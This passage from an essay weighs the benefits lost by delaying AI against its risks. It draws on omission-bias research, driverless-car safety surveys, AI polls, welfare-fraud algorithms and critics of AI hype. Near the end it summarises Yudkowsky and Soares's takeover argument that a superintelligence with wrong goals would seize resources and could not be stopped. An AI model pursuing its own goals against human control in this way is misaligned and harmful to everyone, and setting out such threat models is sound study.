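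The last habit is system neglect, in which people concentrate on one danger and overlook the effects that a rule against it will have elsewhere, as in the arsenic case. Sunstein thinks experts sometimes disagree with the public because experts consider a technology's benefits as well as its harms.

The biases on Sunstein's list can also make people too relaxed about risk. Nobody remembers an AI takeover, so the availability heuristic should lead people to underrate that danger. Loss aversion can work against precaution, since someone who already relies on a chatbot would feel a ban as a loss. The list helps explain how people misjudge risks, but it can't show that a particular call for caution is mistaken.

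### A vaccine that might kill the child

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, asked people to imagine that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would itself kill some children. Participants gave the highest death rate from the vaccine at which they would still vaccinate.

Parents who cared only about their child's survival would accept any vaccine that killed fewer than 10 children in 10,000, the death rate without vaccination. Most participants set their limit well below 9, and the reluctant ones would accept about 5 on average. Someone whose limit is 5 would refuse a vaccine that kills 6 children in 10,000 and leave the child with the higher risk. If the parents of a million children did the same, 400 more children would die. Participants were also reluctant when they imagined themselves as policymakers deciding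 for many children.

In another version, the vaccine was dangerous only to children in a certain risk group, and no test could identify them. The overall chance of death was the same as before, but people became even more reluctant to vaccinate. Limiting the flu's danger to a risk group made no difference. A hospital might similarly reject an AI tool that fails for a type of patient no one can identify, even if the tool would save more patients than it harmed.

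Ritov and Baron call this reluctance omission bias, a preference for harm through inaction over a smaller harm through action. In *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, Asch, Baron and colleagues studied real decisions by mailing 200 surveys to readers of a magazine that had argued both sides of the whooping cough vaccine. They concluded that omission bias played a part in some parents' refusals, though these readers were not typical parents. Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, questioned whether the vaccination research had demonstrated a bias.

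People's judgment of a decision also depends on what they learn afterwards. *Outcome Knowledge, Regret, and Omission Bias* (Ritov and Baron, 1995) describes an experiment in which people thought better of a factory manager who changed the production process than of one who left it alone. They reversed this judgment once they learned that the rejected option would have turned out even better. After a pause on frontier AI, nobody would learn exactly what the forgone models could have done, so officials might escape blame for a harmful pause or get no credit for one that prevented a disaster.

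### Doing harm and allowing it

Many philosophers think it is worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one. In a well-known 1967 example from Philippa Foot, a hospital could save five patients by making a gas, but this would release deadly fumes into the room of another patient, whom nobody can move. Foot thought the hospital should not make the gas, even though five people would die instead of one. In her view, the duty not to injure people is generally stricter than the duty to help them.

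The vaccine case is different because the same child faces both dangers, and nobody dies to save someone else. Ritov and Baron accept that the distinction between acts and omissions is sometimes relevant, but they object that people extend it to cases where it isn't.

A scan reader used on consenting patients is more like the vaccine, at least if the patients it might harm are also the ones it might help. A frontier model that could kill people who never agreed to the risk is more like the gas. Foot's distinction therefore partly supports Haggstrom's complaint about consent, and a government could reasonably refuse to allow such a model even if it would save more lives on average.

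But a government that imposes a pause is also acting. An official who forbids a company to sell a treatment that patients want is stopping someone else from helping them, which is more than failing to help them herself. This objection is strongest against a ban on a finished medical tool and weaker against a slowdown in frontier models, because the cure doesn't exist yet and may never exist.

### How safe a driverless car has to be

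Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked 1,745 Americans about a ride from a company such as Uber or Lyft. Half considered a self-driving car and half a human driver, and they said how many of the average driver's accidents the car or driver would have to avoid for them to accept the ride. Only 11 percent would accept a self-driving car that was 10 percent safer than the average driver, as in Kalra and Groves's early-release scenario.

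One reason people turn down self-driving cars that are only slightly safer than the average driver is that they overrate their own driving. In one survey, the typical participant thought two thirds of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. In a second survey, of 896 people, the typical participant claimed to be safer than 76 percent of American drivers. A driver who really was that safe would have good reason to turn down such a car.

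People's overconfidence in their own driving did not fully explain why they wanted self-driving cars to be safer than most drivers. In an experiment by Shariff and colleagues with 1,925 online workers, people on average wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79 percent of drivers, but a human driver to be safer than only 68 percent. Telling half the participants that most people overrate themselves lowered their opinion of their own driving and the standard they set for human drivers, but did not clearly change their standard for self-driving cars.

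Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, indirectly measured how safe people want self-driving cars to be, using a sample of 499 people in China. Each person considered either human-driven or self-driving cars and rated how acceptable various death rates would be, from 1 in 1,000 people a year to 1 in 10 million. The researchers compared the death rates that the same share of each group would accept.

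In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated this with 549 people in South Korea. Half of them would accept about one death a year per 100,000 people from human drivers, but only one per 450,000 from self-driving cars. Averaged over different levels of acceptance, Koreans wanted self-driving cars to be 5.5 times as safe as human-driven ones, and the Chinese participants wanted them to be 4.7 times as safe. In a later test, students accepted the risk of a self-driving taxi as readily as that of an ordinary taxi when the self-driving one was five times as safe as the average driver. The samples were not representative, and people find very small probabilities hard to judge.

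These answers can't simply become a legal standard. Actual road deaths in South Korea were about eight times the rate that half the Korean respondents called acceptable for human drivers, yet people there still drive. They tolerate the danger because cars are useful, and the questionnaire did not ask them to give up cars.

A person might also refuse to ride in a driverless car but be happy for others to use one. DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports British views on both using the cars and allowing them on the roads. About 37 percent of people would use a driverless car if it were as safe as a careful and competent human driver, 57 percent if it were slightly safer, and about 75 percent if it were much safer. In a separate survey in February 2025, support for allowing driverless cars widely on British roads almost doubled if the cars would cut deaths and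 serious injuries by 10 percent rather than leave them unchanged.

British law will require at least the first of those levels, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. If people behave as they told DG Cities they would, a car could pass the legal test and most people would still not use it. Regulators could then lower the standard without saving many lives.

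A good safety record like Waymo's may not be enough to persuade people to ride in driverless taxis. When YouGov polled 1,002 American adults in August 2025, 78 percent said they would choose a taxi with a human driver if cost and convenience were the same, and 9 percent said they would choose a driverless one. Some may not have known Waymo's record, and others may have wanted to protect drivers' jobs. Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026) found in *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* that American drivers had become less comfortable with robotaxis over those years.

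### What the public wants from AI development

Polls about AI in general also show a strong preference for caution. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports on a 2025 Gallup poll that asked about a tradeoff. Gallup conducted it for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* describes an Axios Harris poll from the same year that asked about a similar choice for companies.

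The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, reports results from its own 2025 poll in *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*. The newest of these polls is from the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, and Labow (2026) describes it in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

| Poll | People asked | Question or choice | Answers |
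|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup (Vigers and Lall) | US adults, 2025 | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules | 80% keep the rules, 9% go faster, 11% unsure |
| Axios Harris (The Daily Beast) | US public, 2025 | Get AI right even if progress is slower, or advance quickly despite errors | 77% get it right, 23% advance quickly |
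| Future of Life Institute | US adults, 2025 | An immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% in favour |
| AP-NORC (Labow) | 2,140 US adults, September 2026 | Whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

Only the third question is about a pause, and as worded it describes a strong form of precaution. Answers to the others are compatible with support for much milder measures. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may want a pause on frontier models, or only fewer chatbots in schools. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September 2026, reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

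Support for a pause on AI research depends somewhat on how the question is worded. In 2023, Rethink Priorities asked American adults a neutrally worded question and found that 51 percent supported a pause, while YouGov's polls had found 58 to 61 percent support.

None of the questions in the table mentions patients who might die during a delay. People think better of AI when a question mentions medicine. In April 2025, 59 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac University (2025) that AI would do more good than harm in medical advances, while 54 percent expected more harm than good in education. In early 2026, NBC News asked 1,000 registered voters about AI in general, and 57 percent thought its drawbacks outweighed its benefits, according to The Washington Times (2026).

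Telling people about AI's benefits does not necessarily make them want faster development. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that most Americans considered the benefits of very advanced AI a good reason to develop it, yet most favoured slow and heavily regulated development. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation presented 1,202 adults with the argument that regulation may harm innovation. Many were receptive to it, but majorities of both parties supported all five proposals for regulating AI.

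Most people would also want a person to help read medical scans even if the AI tool had proved more accurate (Quinnipiac University, 2026). Keeping a person involved need not lead to more deaths, since radiologists can work with the AI, as they did in the Swedish breast screening trial.

It is also unclear whether fear of extinction explains the support for slowing down. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people, in which threats to jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people and extinction had the least. But people in the Future of Life Institute's poll put extinction and the replacement of humans near the top when they rated a list of reasons against advanced AI. A frontier pause might therefore disappoint many of its supporters if existing models kept displacing workers.

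### What AI researchers want

AI researchers are divided over how fast AI should progress. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked some respondents what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 percent chose a slower pace, 27 percent the current one and 38 percent a faster one.

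The survey dates from late 2023, when the "current" pace meant something quite different. Some participants also disliked its questions about extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, regretted taking part because the survey never specified how AI would kill everyone.

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) reports another survey, which asked American voters and AI experts whether to speed up AI progress, keep the current rate, slow down or pause indefinitely. The voters wanted slower development than the experts did. Experts know more about the technology, but many earn their living from it, and their expertise doesn't entitle them to accept a risk on everyone else's behalf.

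### Consent to a gamble

Polls matter most for the question of consent. If most people favour a pause, a company can't defend a launch that could kill everyone on the grounds that people want the benefits. But these polls cover only Americans, and Haggstrom wants the agreement of a majority of the world's population. Some very sick people may also accept far more risk than the national majority would. And polls can't establish whether a delay would save lives.

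Pollsters seem to have rarely asked what chance of extinction people would accept in return for cures or much longer lives. *Should we build ASI*, a personal web page, poses the question as an imaginary global vote on building a superintelligence that would have a 90 percent chance of curing all diseases, letting people live as long as they liked and making everyone extremely rich, and a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. Under Bostrom's simplest life-expectancy model, the better vote would be yes. Under Jones's model, it would be no if AI only made people richer, but yes if it also doubled life expectancy.

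A proper survey would need a third option, such as waiting 20 years for a safer launch. Researchers could give different groups different chances of extinction, as Liu and colleagues did with the danger on the roads. If about as many people accepted a 10 percent chance of extinction as a 1 percent chance, they would probably be neglecting the size of the risk, and a government should hesitate to treat their votes as informed consent.

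## How critics of present-day AI harms treat forgone benefits

A vote that trades a risk of extinction for a cure to every disease assumes that somebody can deliver the cure, and many critics of present-day AI harms would dispute that assumption. They seldom estimate the benefits that delay would forgo, but they argue that companies exaggerate those benefits, that the people who gain are not the people who get hurt, that useful tools don't require giant models, and that the money would do more good elsewhere. Other researchers worry about many of the same harms but think that failing to use AI can be a harm too.

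### Whether companies exaggerate the benefits

In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat the fear that AI will take over the world as a symptom of corporate hype, and they are just as scornful of the hopes for AI. *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, an extract in Literary Hub, lists what the public has been told to expect, including medical care for people who can't get a doctor, a cure for cancer, and self-driving cars that are "perpetually just around the corner".

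Self-driving cars are a poor example of a promised benefit that failed to arrive. Companies promised them too early for years, but Waymo's taxis are now in everyday use and have a good safety record. According to the entry on *The AI Con* in Kris Yotam's wiki, a reviewer for the site LLRX complained that the book pays limited attention to the potential benefits of generative AI.

In *Artificial Power*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) ask for evidence that AI's benefits are as large as the hype. They describe a review of 62 studies that used machine learning to diagnose COVID-19 from chest X-rays, and the review found that every study was flawed. They also complain that companies publicise their own unreviewed research and newspapers repeat it.

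This is a fair demand, and some tools meet it. The Swedish screening trial found more cancers with much less work for radiologists, while the independent trial in Kenya found no clear gain for patients. It would have been a mistake to dismiss both tools as hype, and probably also to believe the advertising for both.

Brennan and colleagues call it indisputable that AI could meaningfully help cancer research, even though their chapter's heading is "AI's benefits are overstated and underproven". They deny that this help depends on letting the largest AI companies grow without restraint, and they point out that any cure would still need clinical testing, possibly for years. They also note that the Trump administration proposed cutting $4 billion from the National Institutes of Health. That proposal conflicts with the goal of finding cures sooner, since the agency spends more on cancer than on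 any other field of study.

The data scientist Rachel Thomas raises a related worry about medicine in *“AI will cure cancer” misunderstands both AI and medicine* (2024). Thomas accepts that AI has made remarkable strides, such as detecting Parkinson's disease from images of the retina, but questions how much patients will notice. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Could AI slow science?*, go further and question whether AI will speed up discovery at all. Scientists already publish far more papers than they used to without making discoveries correspondingly faster, so AI that helps them write more might only increase the number of papers.

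If these critics are right, delaying AI forgoes fewer benefits, but still some. In the earlier example of a year's delay to frontier AI, if the benefits were exaggerated tenfold, the delay would cause one million deaths instead of ten million. A one in 8,000 chance of preventing extinction would then be enough to justify it, instead of one in 800. But AI that is much weaker than advertised is presumably also less likely to cause extinction, so anyone who lowers their estimate of the benefits should lower their estimate of that risk too.

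Present-day harms don't necessarily shrink when an AI tool works badly. Face recognition can be too inaccurate to catch thieves and still get innocent shoppers thrown out of a shop. This is the strongest part of the critics' argument about hype, because a tool that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh against the harm. But the argument needs recent evidence, because AI tools can improve quickly. *Artificial Power* came out in June 2025, and programmers in METR's studies went from losing time with AI to probably saving it in about a year.

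### Different winners and losers

Calculations of the benefits lost by delaying AI add everyone's gains together, and critics of present-day AI harms object to this. Scroll.in reports that Bender and Hanna suggest asking who benefits from a technology, who is harmed, and what recourse those people have. According to GeekWire, they think the biggest benefits go to the companies that sell the software or use AI as an excuse for something else.

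Welfare fraud detection shows why critics ask who benefits from an AI system and who is harmed by it. Taxpayers save money when the software works, but when it fails, the people it wrongly accuses are often poor and may have no practical way to appeal. Dutch officials using an algorithm to look for childcare benefits fraud wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The government resigned over this in 2021. In Michigan, a similar system falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud.

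In Graham and Wiener's terms, such a tool transfers or transforms a risk. A mammogram reader is different because the women its mistakes might harm are also the ones it might save. Brennan and colleagues give a commercial example, the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face recognition system persistently flagged people of colour as security risks. The Federal Trade Commission barred the company from using the technology for five years. Rite Aid lost whatever the system had saved it by reducing theft, but the customers who were wrongly accused had never agreed to bear the harm that came with those savings.

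The people who make these decisions may also misjudge what those affected want. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which people who did not receive benefits overestimated how much recipients trusted AI in welfare decisions, even when paid for accurate guesses. Offering recipients a right of appeal raised their trust only slightly.

Poor people can lose from precaution as well as from AI, and none of this shows that delay favours them. People with good doctors lose little if an AI assistant arrives late, but Penda's patients in Nairobi may have fewer alternatives. Passengers also can't choose a safer driver for an oncoming car. The critics are right to ask who wins and who loses, but the same question applies to the ban.

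### Useful tools without giant models

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), objects to what she calls the "one giant model" approach. In an interview for the AI Now Institute (2026), she argued that companies have abandoned the engineering principle of building a specific tool for a specific purpose, and that their tools are worse because nobody has properly defined the task. DAIR wants small, community-based organisations to build models for their own needs. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Gebru's earlier paper with the philosopher Émile Torres also urged researchers to concentrate on well-defined systems.

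The journalist Karen Hao offers AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won its creators a Nobel Prize, as an example of this approach. MIT News quotes her describing it as a small model for a "well-scoped problem". *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) likewise recommends many specific scientific and social goals instead of a single general one.

If useful tools are mostly narrow, people could stop building larger general models and lose very little. The medical evidence largely supports that premise, since Transpara and the software behind rentosertib are both specialised. Gebru could accept Newton's demand that a slowdown exempt medical devices without conceding anything.

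But Penda's assistant, the machine-checked software proofs and the discovery of PHP's flaws all depended on general models. Perhaps someone could have built a narrow tool for each job, but nobody had, and a small clinic can't commission its own language model. AlphaFold also came from Google DeepMind, a large laboratory that Gebru and Hao criticise, and it shares some technical ideas with language models. The argument for narrow tools works well for existing scan readers, but much less well for jobs that involve reading, writing and programming.

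### What else the money could buy

Brennan and colleagues complain that American governments give data centres billions of dollars in tax exemptions that could have paid for teachers, roads and libraries. A choice between AI and no AI leaves out these other uses of the money. A town might get more from ten teachers than from software that helps its existing teachers, even if the software works perfectly.

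Whether the town would get the teachers depends on whose money would have gone to AI. If a city cancels its own AI project, it can spend the budget on something else. If it stops a company from building a data centre, the investors' money doesn't go to the schools. A tax exemption costs the public a great deal if the company would have come anyway, but nothing if it would otherwise have built elsewhere.

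Researchers have sometimes measured how well a cheaper alternative to AI works. American courts have long struggled with defendants missing hearings, and some have bought software to predict who will miss them. Alissa Fishbane, Aurelie Ouss and Anuj Shah reported in *Behavioral Nudges Reduce Failure to Appear for Court* (2020) that a clearer summons form in New York City reduced missed appearances by about 13 percent, and text message reminders by about 21 percent. The study covered people summoned for minor offences, so reminders might work less well for those facing serious charges. Even so, a court that hasn't tried text messages can't attribute all its missed hearings to a lack of AI.

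### Underuse as a harm

Luciano Floridi, Josh Cowls and colleagues (2018) took a different view in *AI4People*, an ethical framework for European policymakers. They said a society could use AI well, misuse it, or underuse it out of fear, ignorance or misplaced concern, and they counted the opportunities lost through underuse as a downside. Underuse could result from clumsy regulation, too little investment or a public backlash like those against genetically modified crops and nuclear power.

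They didn't think this weakened the case for ethics. They paired each opportunity with a danger. For example, AI could extend what people can do or take away their control. They also argued that people who trust the safeguards will accept more AI, so good rules could reduce both misuse and underuse. This seems plausible for driverless cars, given Kalra's warning about public anger after a crash. But the framework has no method for deciding when a society is underusing AI, so advocates of any AI product can claim that people are underusing it.

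In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) quantified one possible case of forgone benefits, using data on roughly 750,000 defendants in New York City from 2008 to 2013. After an arrest, a judge decided whether the defendant would wait for trial at home or in jail. State law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court.

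The researchers trained software to predict a defendant's risk of missing court from age, charges and criminal record. Judges had released nearly half of the 1 percent of defendants whom the software rated riskiest, and more than half of those released missed court. In a simulation, replacing the judges' choices with the software's reduced "crime", here mainly missed court appearances, by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9 percent without more missed appearances.

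For every 1,000 defendants, the judges jailed about 264, and about 112 of the others missed court. The software could have reduced the number who missed court to 84 without jailing more people, or the number jailed to 153 without more people missing court. In the second case, a city that refused to use the software would be keeping 111 people in jail with no gain in attendance.

Nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court, which made the software hard to evaluate. Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that some judges are more lenient than others but receive broadly similar cases. They started with defendants whom lenient judges had released, had the software choose which of them to jail as well, and compared the result with that of stricter judges. This tests the software's choices of additional people to jail, because the outcomes of the released defendants are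 known. The estimate of how many jailed people a city could release is less secure, because it depends on guesses about what they would have done if released.

The software had no data on defendants' race, but without further instructions, the group it would have jailed was slightly more heavily Black than the group the judges jailed. When the researchers required equal release rates for all racial groups, missed court appearances would still have fallen by about 23 percent.

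In July 2018 more than 100 civil rights organisations published a joint statement against such tools. One objection was that arrest records reflect where the police choose to look, so software trained on them may repeat the pattern. The organisations also objected in principle to jailing legally innocent people based on statistics about other people. The simulation can't settle that objection, but judges were already jailing people based on predictions, with no published error rate.

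In practice, judges can also ignore the software. Kentucky required judges to consider risk scores from 2011. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) reported that releases rose only a little and that judges gradually returned to their old habits. Missed appearances also rose slightly. As with Penda's clinicians and their red alerts, adopting a tool may bring much less benefit than following its advice would.

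What survives these objections is a test. Before a government withdraws a biased tool, it should measure the bias of whoever will make the decisions instead. For each group of people, the sum is:

**Wrongful accusations avoided = those made with the tool − those made by its replacement**

Withdrawing the tool hurts any group whose members would be wrongly accused more often under the process that replaces it. The government also has to check how many real cases each process misses, because a caseworker could avoid all wrongful accusations by investigating no one.

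### Amsterdam's welfare software

Amsterdam ran this test, which few governments do. Its Smart Check software gave each welfare application a risk score based on 15 characteristics, and city staff would investigate those with high scores. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more faulty applications, spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describe what happened, using code and results that the city disclosed.

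The city trained its first version on about 3,400 past investigations. That version was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Caseworkers were also biased, but they more often wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women.

Even this depends on the definition of bias. The table gives the first version's results per 1,000 applicants in each group, calculated from Lighthouse Reports' percentages.

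| Result | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |
| Share of faultless applicants flagged | 26% | 44% |

Non-Dutch applicants were more likely to face a pointless investigation. But a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong, so by that measure the software treated Dutch people worse. When two groups differ in how often their applications are faulty, reducing one gap tends to widen another. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because an investigation can involve bank statements, interviews and home visits.

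Its data scientists then gave some past cases more weight than others when training the software. On old applications, this removed most of the gap between nationalities, and the software also seemed at that stage to be about 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. The Dutch Algorithm Register, a public list of government software, listed equal treatment as one of the software's advantages.

The result didn't last in a live pilot in 2023. The software processed nearly 1,600 applications, flagged more people than before and was no better at finding faulty applications. It now wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. The Pulitzer Center article says that caseworkers reviewed the same applications during the pilot, but Lighthouse Reports says that the software replaced them, which made a direct comparison of bias impossible.

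In November 2023 the city ended the pilot and went back to using its caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, found this hard to accept because going back was also a decision. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff.

Judging by the pilot, though, applicants lost little. The software's errors fell on the same groups as the caseworkers' errors, and it would have put more people through investigations. Raising the score needed for a flag could easily have reduced the number flagged, but nobody had a ready solution for the bias. The main loss was perhaps the further 12 months of testing that the project's manager wanted, along with the chance to correct the caseworkers' errors. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare system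 but postponed it several times.

The council that represents applicants had opposed Smart Check from the start. Anke van der Vliet, a council member, said they had always thought the old process was discriminatory too. The council considered the software disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, and its members cared more about living costs and the city's distrust of them.

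The city spent an estimated €535,000 on the project, which the projected savings would have recovered in about three months. If a caseworker costs €80,000 a year, the same money would have paid for six to seven caseworkers for a year, and one city councillor wondered about hiring people to talk to residents instead. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate, had a better idea than either the software or the extra staff, asking why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

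### Resilience instead of restriction

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor share the camp's suspicion of hype but are warier of restricting AI. *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a separate species. They distinguish between inventing a better method, building a product with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. The last step can take decades. Factories, for example, had to be redesigned around electric motors before electricity made them much more productive.

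If slow adoption is the bottleneck, a one-year pause on frontier models might delay most benefits by much less than a year, because hospitals and companies would still be learning to use existing ones. Driverless cars and Penda's ignored alerts are consistent with this. Programming is less so, since a programmer can start using a new model the day it comes out.

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting powerful AI to a few hands. They think such restrictions become hard to enforce as the technology gets cheaper and concentrate power in a few companies, so that one failure can affect everybody. Like Wildavsky, they would rather build resilience, through measures including accident reporting, whistleblower protection and stronger defences in the places where attackers do harm, such as computer networks. They also deny that rules always slow technology down. A US law passed in 2000, for example,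 helped people use electronic signatures by giving them legal force.

Relying on resilience forgoes few benefits, and it suits dangers that a society can survive and learn from. It is less help to individuals harmed by errors, such as a Rite Aid customer whom a guard has thrown out. A society can be resilient while the same people keep suffering the errors, so the present-harms camp also has reason to want some uses banned. Resilience doesn't help against extinction either, though the two authors consider that danger far more speculative than the catastrophe camp does.

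In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they clarified that by "normal" their essay had not meant harmless or predictable. Two months later they published a joint statement with members of the AI Futures Project, who expect much faster change. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built a strong form of AGI, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived and spread soon. The case for preferring resilience therefore depends partly on a forecast.

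### Schools that banned chatbots

In September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States announced bans on students' use of generative AI. Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* that New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all its students.

Neither district could have known exactly what its pupils would lose. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (November 2026) reports that Stanford researchers reviewed 1,686 papers on AI in education and found only 52, about 3 percent, that could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

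A ban stops pupils from using AI to get explanations as well as to cheat. A narrower rule could try to allow only the explanations, though a teacher can't easily tell which a pupil was getting at home. The evidence so far is too mixed to say that bans are depriving children of much, or that they are protecting them. Bender told KQED that when people worry about students being left behind, she asks "where is everybody going?" That is a reasonable question about learning, but a pupil may also want to know how to use the software that a future employer expects, and a reading or mathematics test would not measure that.

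The districts could at least find out what effect their bans have. New York's ban ends with middle school, so researchers could follow pupils into high school and compare them with pupils in cities without a ban. They would have to record how much pupils use chatbots at home. Otherwise they might repeat the mistake of treating Italy's block on ChatGPT as a month without AI, even though people could get around it.

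### A cancer patient's case for waiting

Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has a personal reason to want faster progress in AI. She carries a mutation that gives her a high risk of several cancers. Carriers have a one in four risk of breast cancer by age 40, twice the average woman's lifetime risk. Pierson is 35 and had her ovaries removed a few weeks before she published *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* in The Atlantic in June 2026. Her former mentor, Dario Amodei, has written that superhuman AI could reduce cancer deaths by 95 percent.

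People who want to slow such AI down are usually accused of letting patients die. The Center for Humane Technology describes this accusation, then disputes the promised cancer cure. Pierson also doubts that AI will cure cancer soon, because it learns fastest where it can practise endlessly, as in chess, while data about cancer are limited and nobody may experiment freely on patients. She thinks scientists and doctors underuse the AI they already have, including AlphaFold and software that reads scans.

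She is closer to Floridi and colleagues than to Bender and Hanna on this point. She is certain that AI will help to cure cancer, and one of her students has already used AI to make a medical discovery. She wants people to get more out of existing systems and companies to take longer over the next ones, and these aims are compatible.

Her reasons for delay come from both camps. She describes the release of Claude Fable 5, when Anthropic feared that people would use the model to develop biological weapons and the government seemed to fear cyberattacks. The catastrophe camp also worries about such mass dangers from very capable models. According to AI Brief's *AI professor argues cancer promise does not justify rushing frontier AI* (2026), she also wants time to deal with AI's effects on jobs, inequality, surveillance, warfare and people's sense of meaning. Jobs, inequality and surveillance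 are central to *Artificial Power*.

The episode also produced a forgone benefit in Pierson's own field. To prevent misuse, Anthropic at first stopped Fable 5 from answering most basic biology questions, which made it less useful for cancer research than weaker models. She takes this as a sign that institutions aren't ready. An opponent of precaution could use it to argue that clumsy safeguards hold back medicine.

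She could make the same choice out of self-interest. Suppose, using invented figures, that faster AI has a one in ten chance of bringing a cure two years sooner, and that she has a 2 percent chance of getting a cancer in those two years that only the cure could stop. A two-year delay would then add 0.2 percentage points to her risk of dying. If she thinks a slower pace would lower her risk of dying from other causes by more than that, she should want the delay. Someone whose cancer has already spread would replace the 2 percent with a far higher number and could reasonably oppose the delay.

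## How those who fear an AI catastrophe treat forgone benefits

Pierson doubts that AI will cure cancer soon. Many people who fear that AI could end humanity are more hopeful about cures than she is. They expect a safe superintelligence to end most diseases, so they can't dismiss the benefits lost to delay as hype, and they have to explain why anyone should accept that loss.

### A percentage point of risk for ten million years

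One explanation, about scale, began as an argument for haste. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom pointed out that stars burn up their energy whether or not anyone uses it. He estimated that about 100 trillion potential human lives are lost for every second before people settle the surrounding galaxies. Someone who wanted the universe to contain as much happiness as possible might conclude that technology should advance at top speed.

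Bostrom thought such a person should care far more about safety. A delay loses a sliver of the future, while extinction loses all of it. As a rough rule:

**Longest delay worth accepting = cut in extinction risk × length of the future**

If civilisation could last a billion years, cutting the risk of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. That benefit would outweigh any estimate of the lives AI might save.

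The billion-year future is doubtful because it requires that nothing else wipe out humanity first. If other disasters had a constant 0.1 percent chance of doing so each year, humanity could expect to last about another 1,000 years, and reducing the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point would justify a delay of only ten years. Bostrom could answer that people spread across many stars would be much harder to wipe out. That may be true, but nearly all of the ten-million-year delay depends on it.

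The rule also gives people who don't exist yet the same weight as the living. Bostrom acknowledged in the same paper that someone who cared only about existing people would have more reason to hurry, because a delay could deprive them of a very long life. His 2026 model takes that view, and the waits it produces are measured in years. Most people probably care about their grandchildren's generation but rather little about settling other galaxies, so it would be politically difficult for a minister to ask a dying patient to wait for the sake of that settlement.

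### Benefits that never arrive

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, make an argument that doesn't depend on the interests of future people. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they say that companies grow AI systems instead of designing them, by adjusting billions of numbers until the system performs well, and that nobody can choose the goals it ends up with. They argue that a superintelligence with slightly wrong goals would take the resources people need to live, and that people would be unable to stop it. On their view, launching one would kill a cancer patient along with everyone else, so she loses nothing if nobody launches it.

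The more likely disaster is, the more this reduces the expected deaths from delay. In the earlier illustration, delaying frontier AI by a year leads to ten million deaths if the launch would have gone well. If the launch had a 95% chance of failing, the delay would lead to half a million expected deaths, compared with nine million if the chance were 10%. Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain of disaster, but most AI researchers are not, and anyone who shares the researchers' estimates still has to account for most of those deaths.

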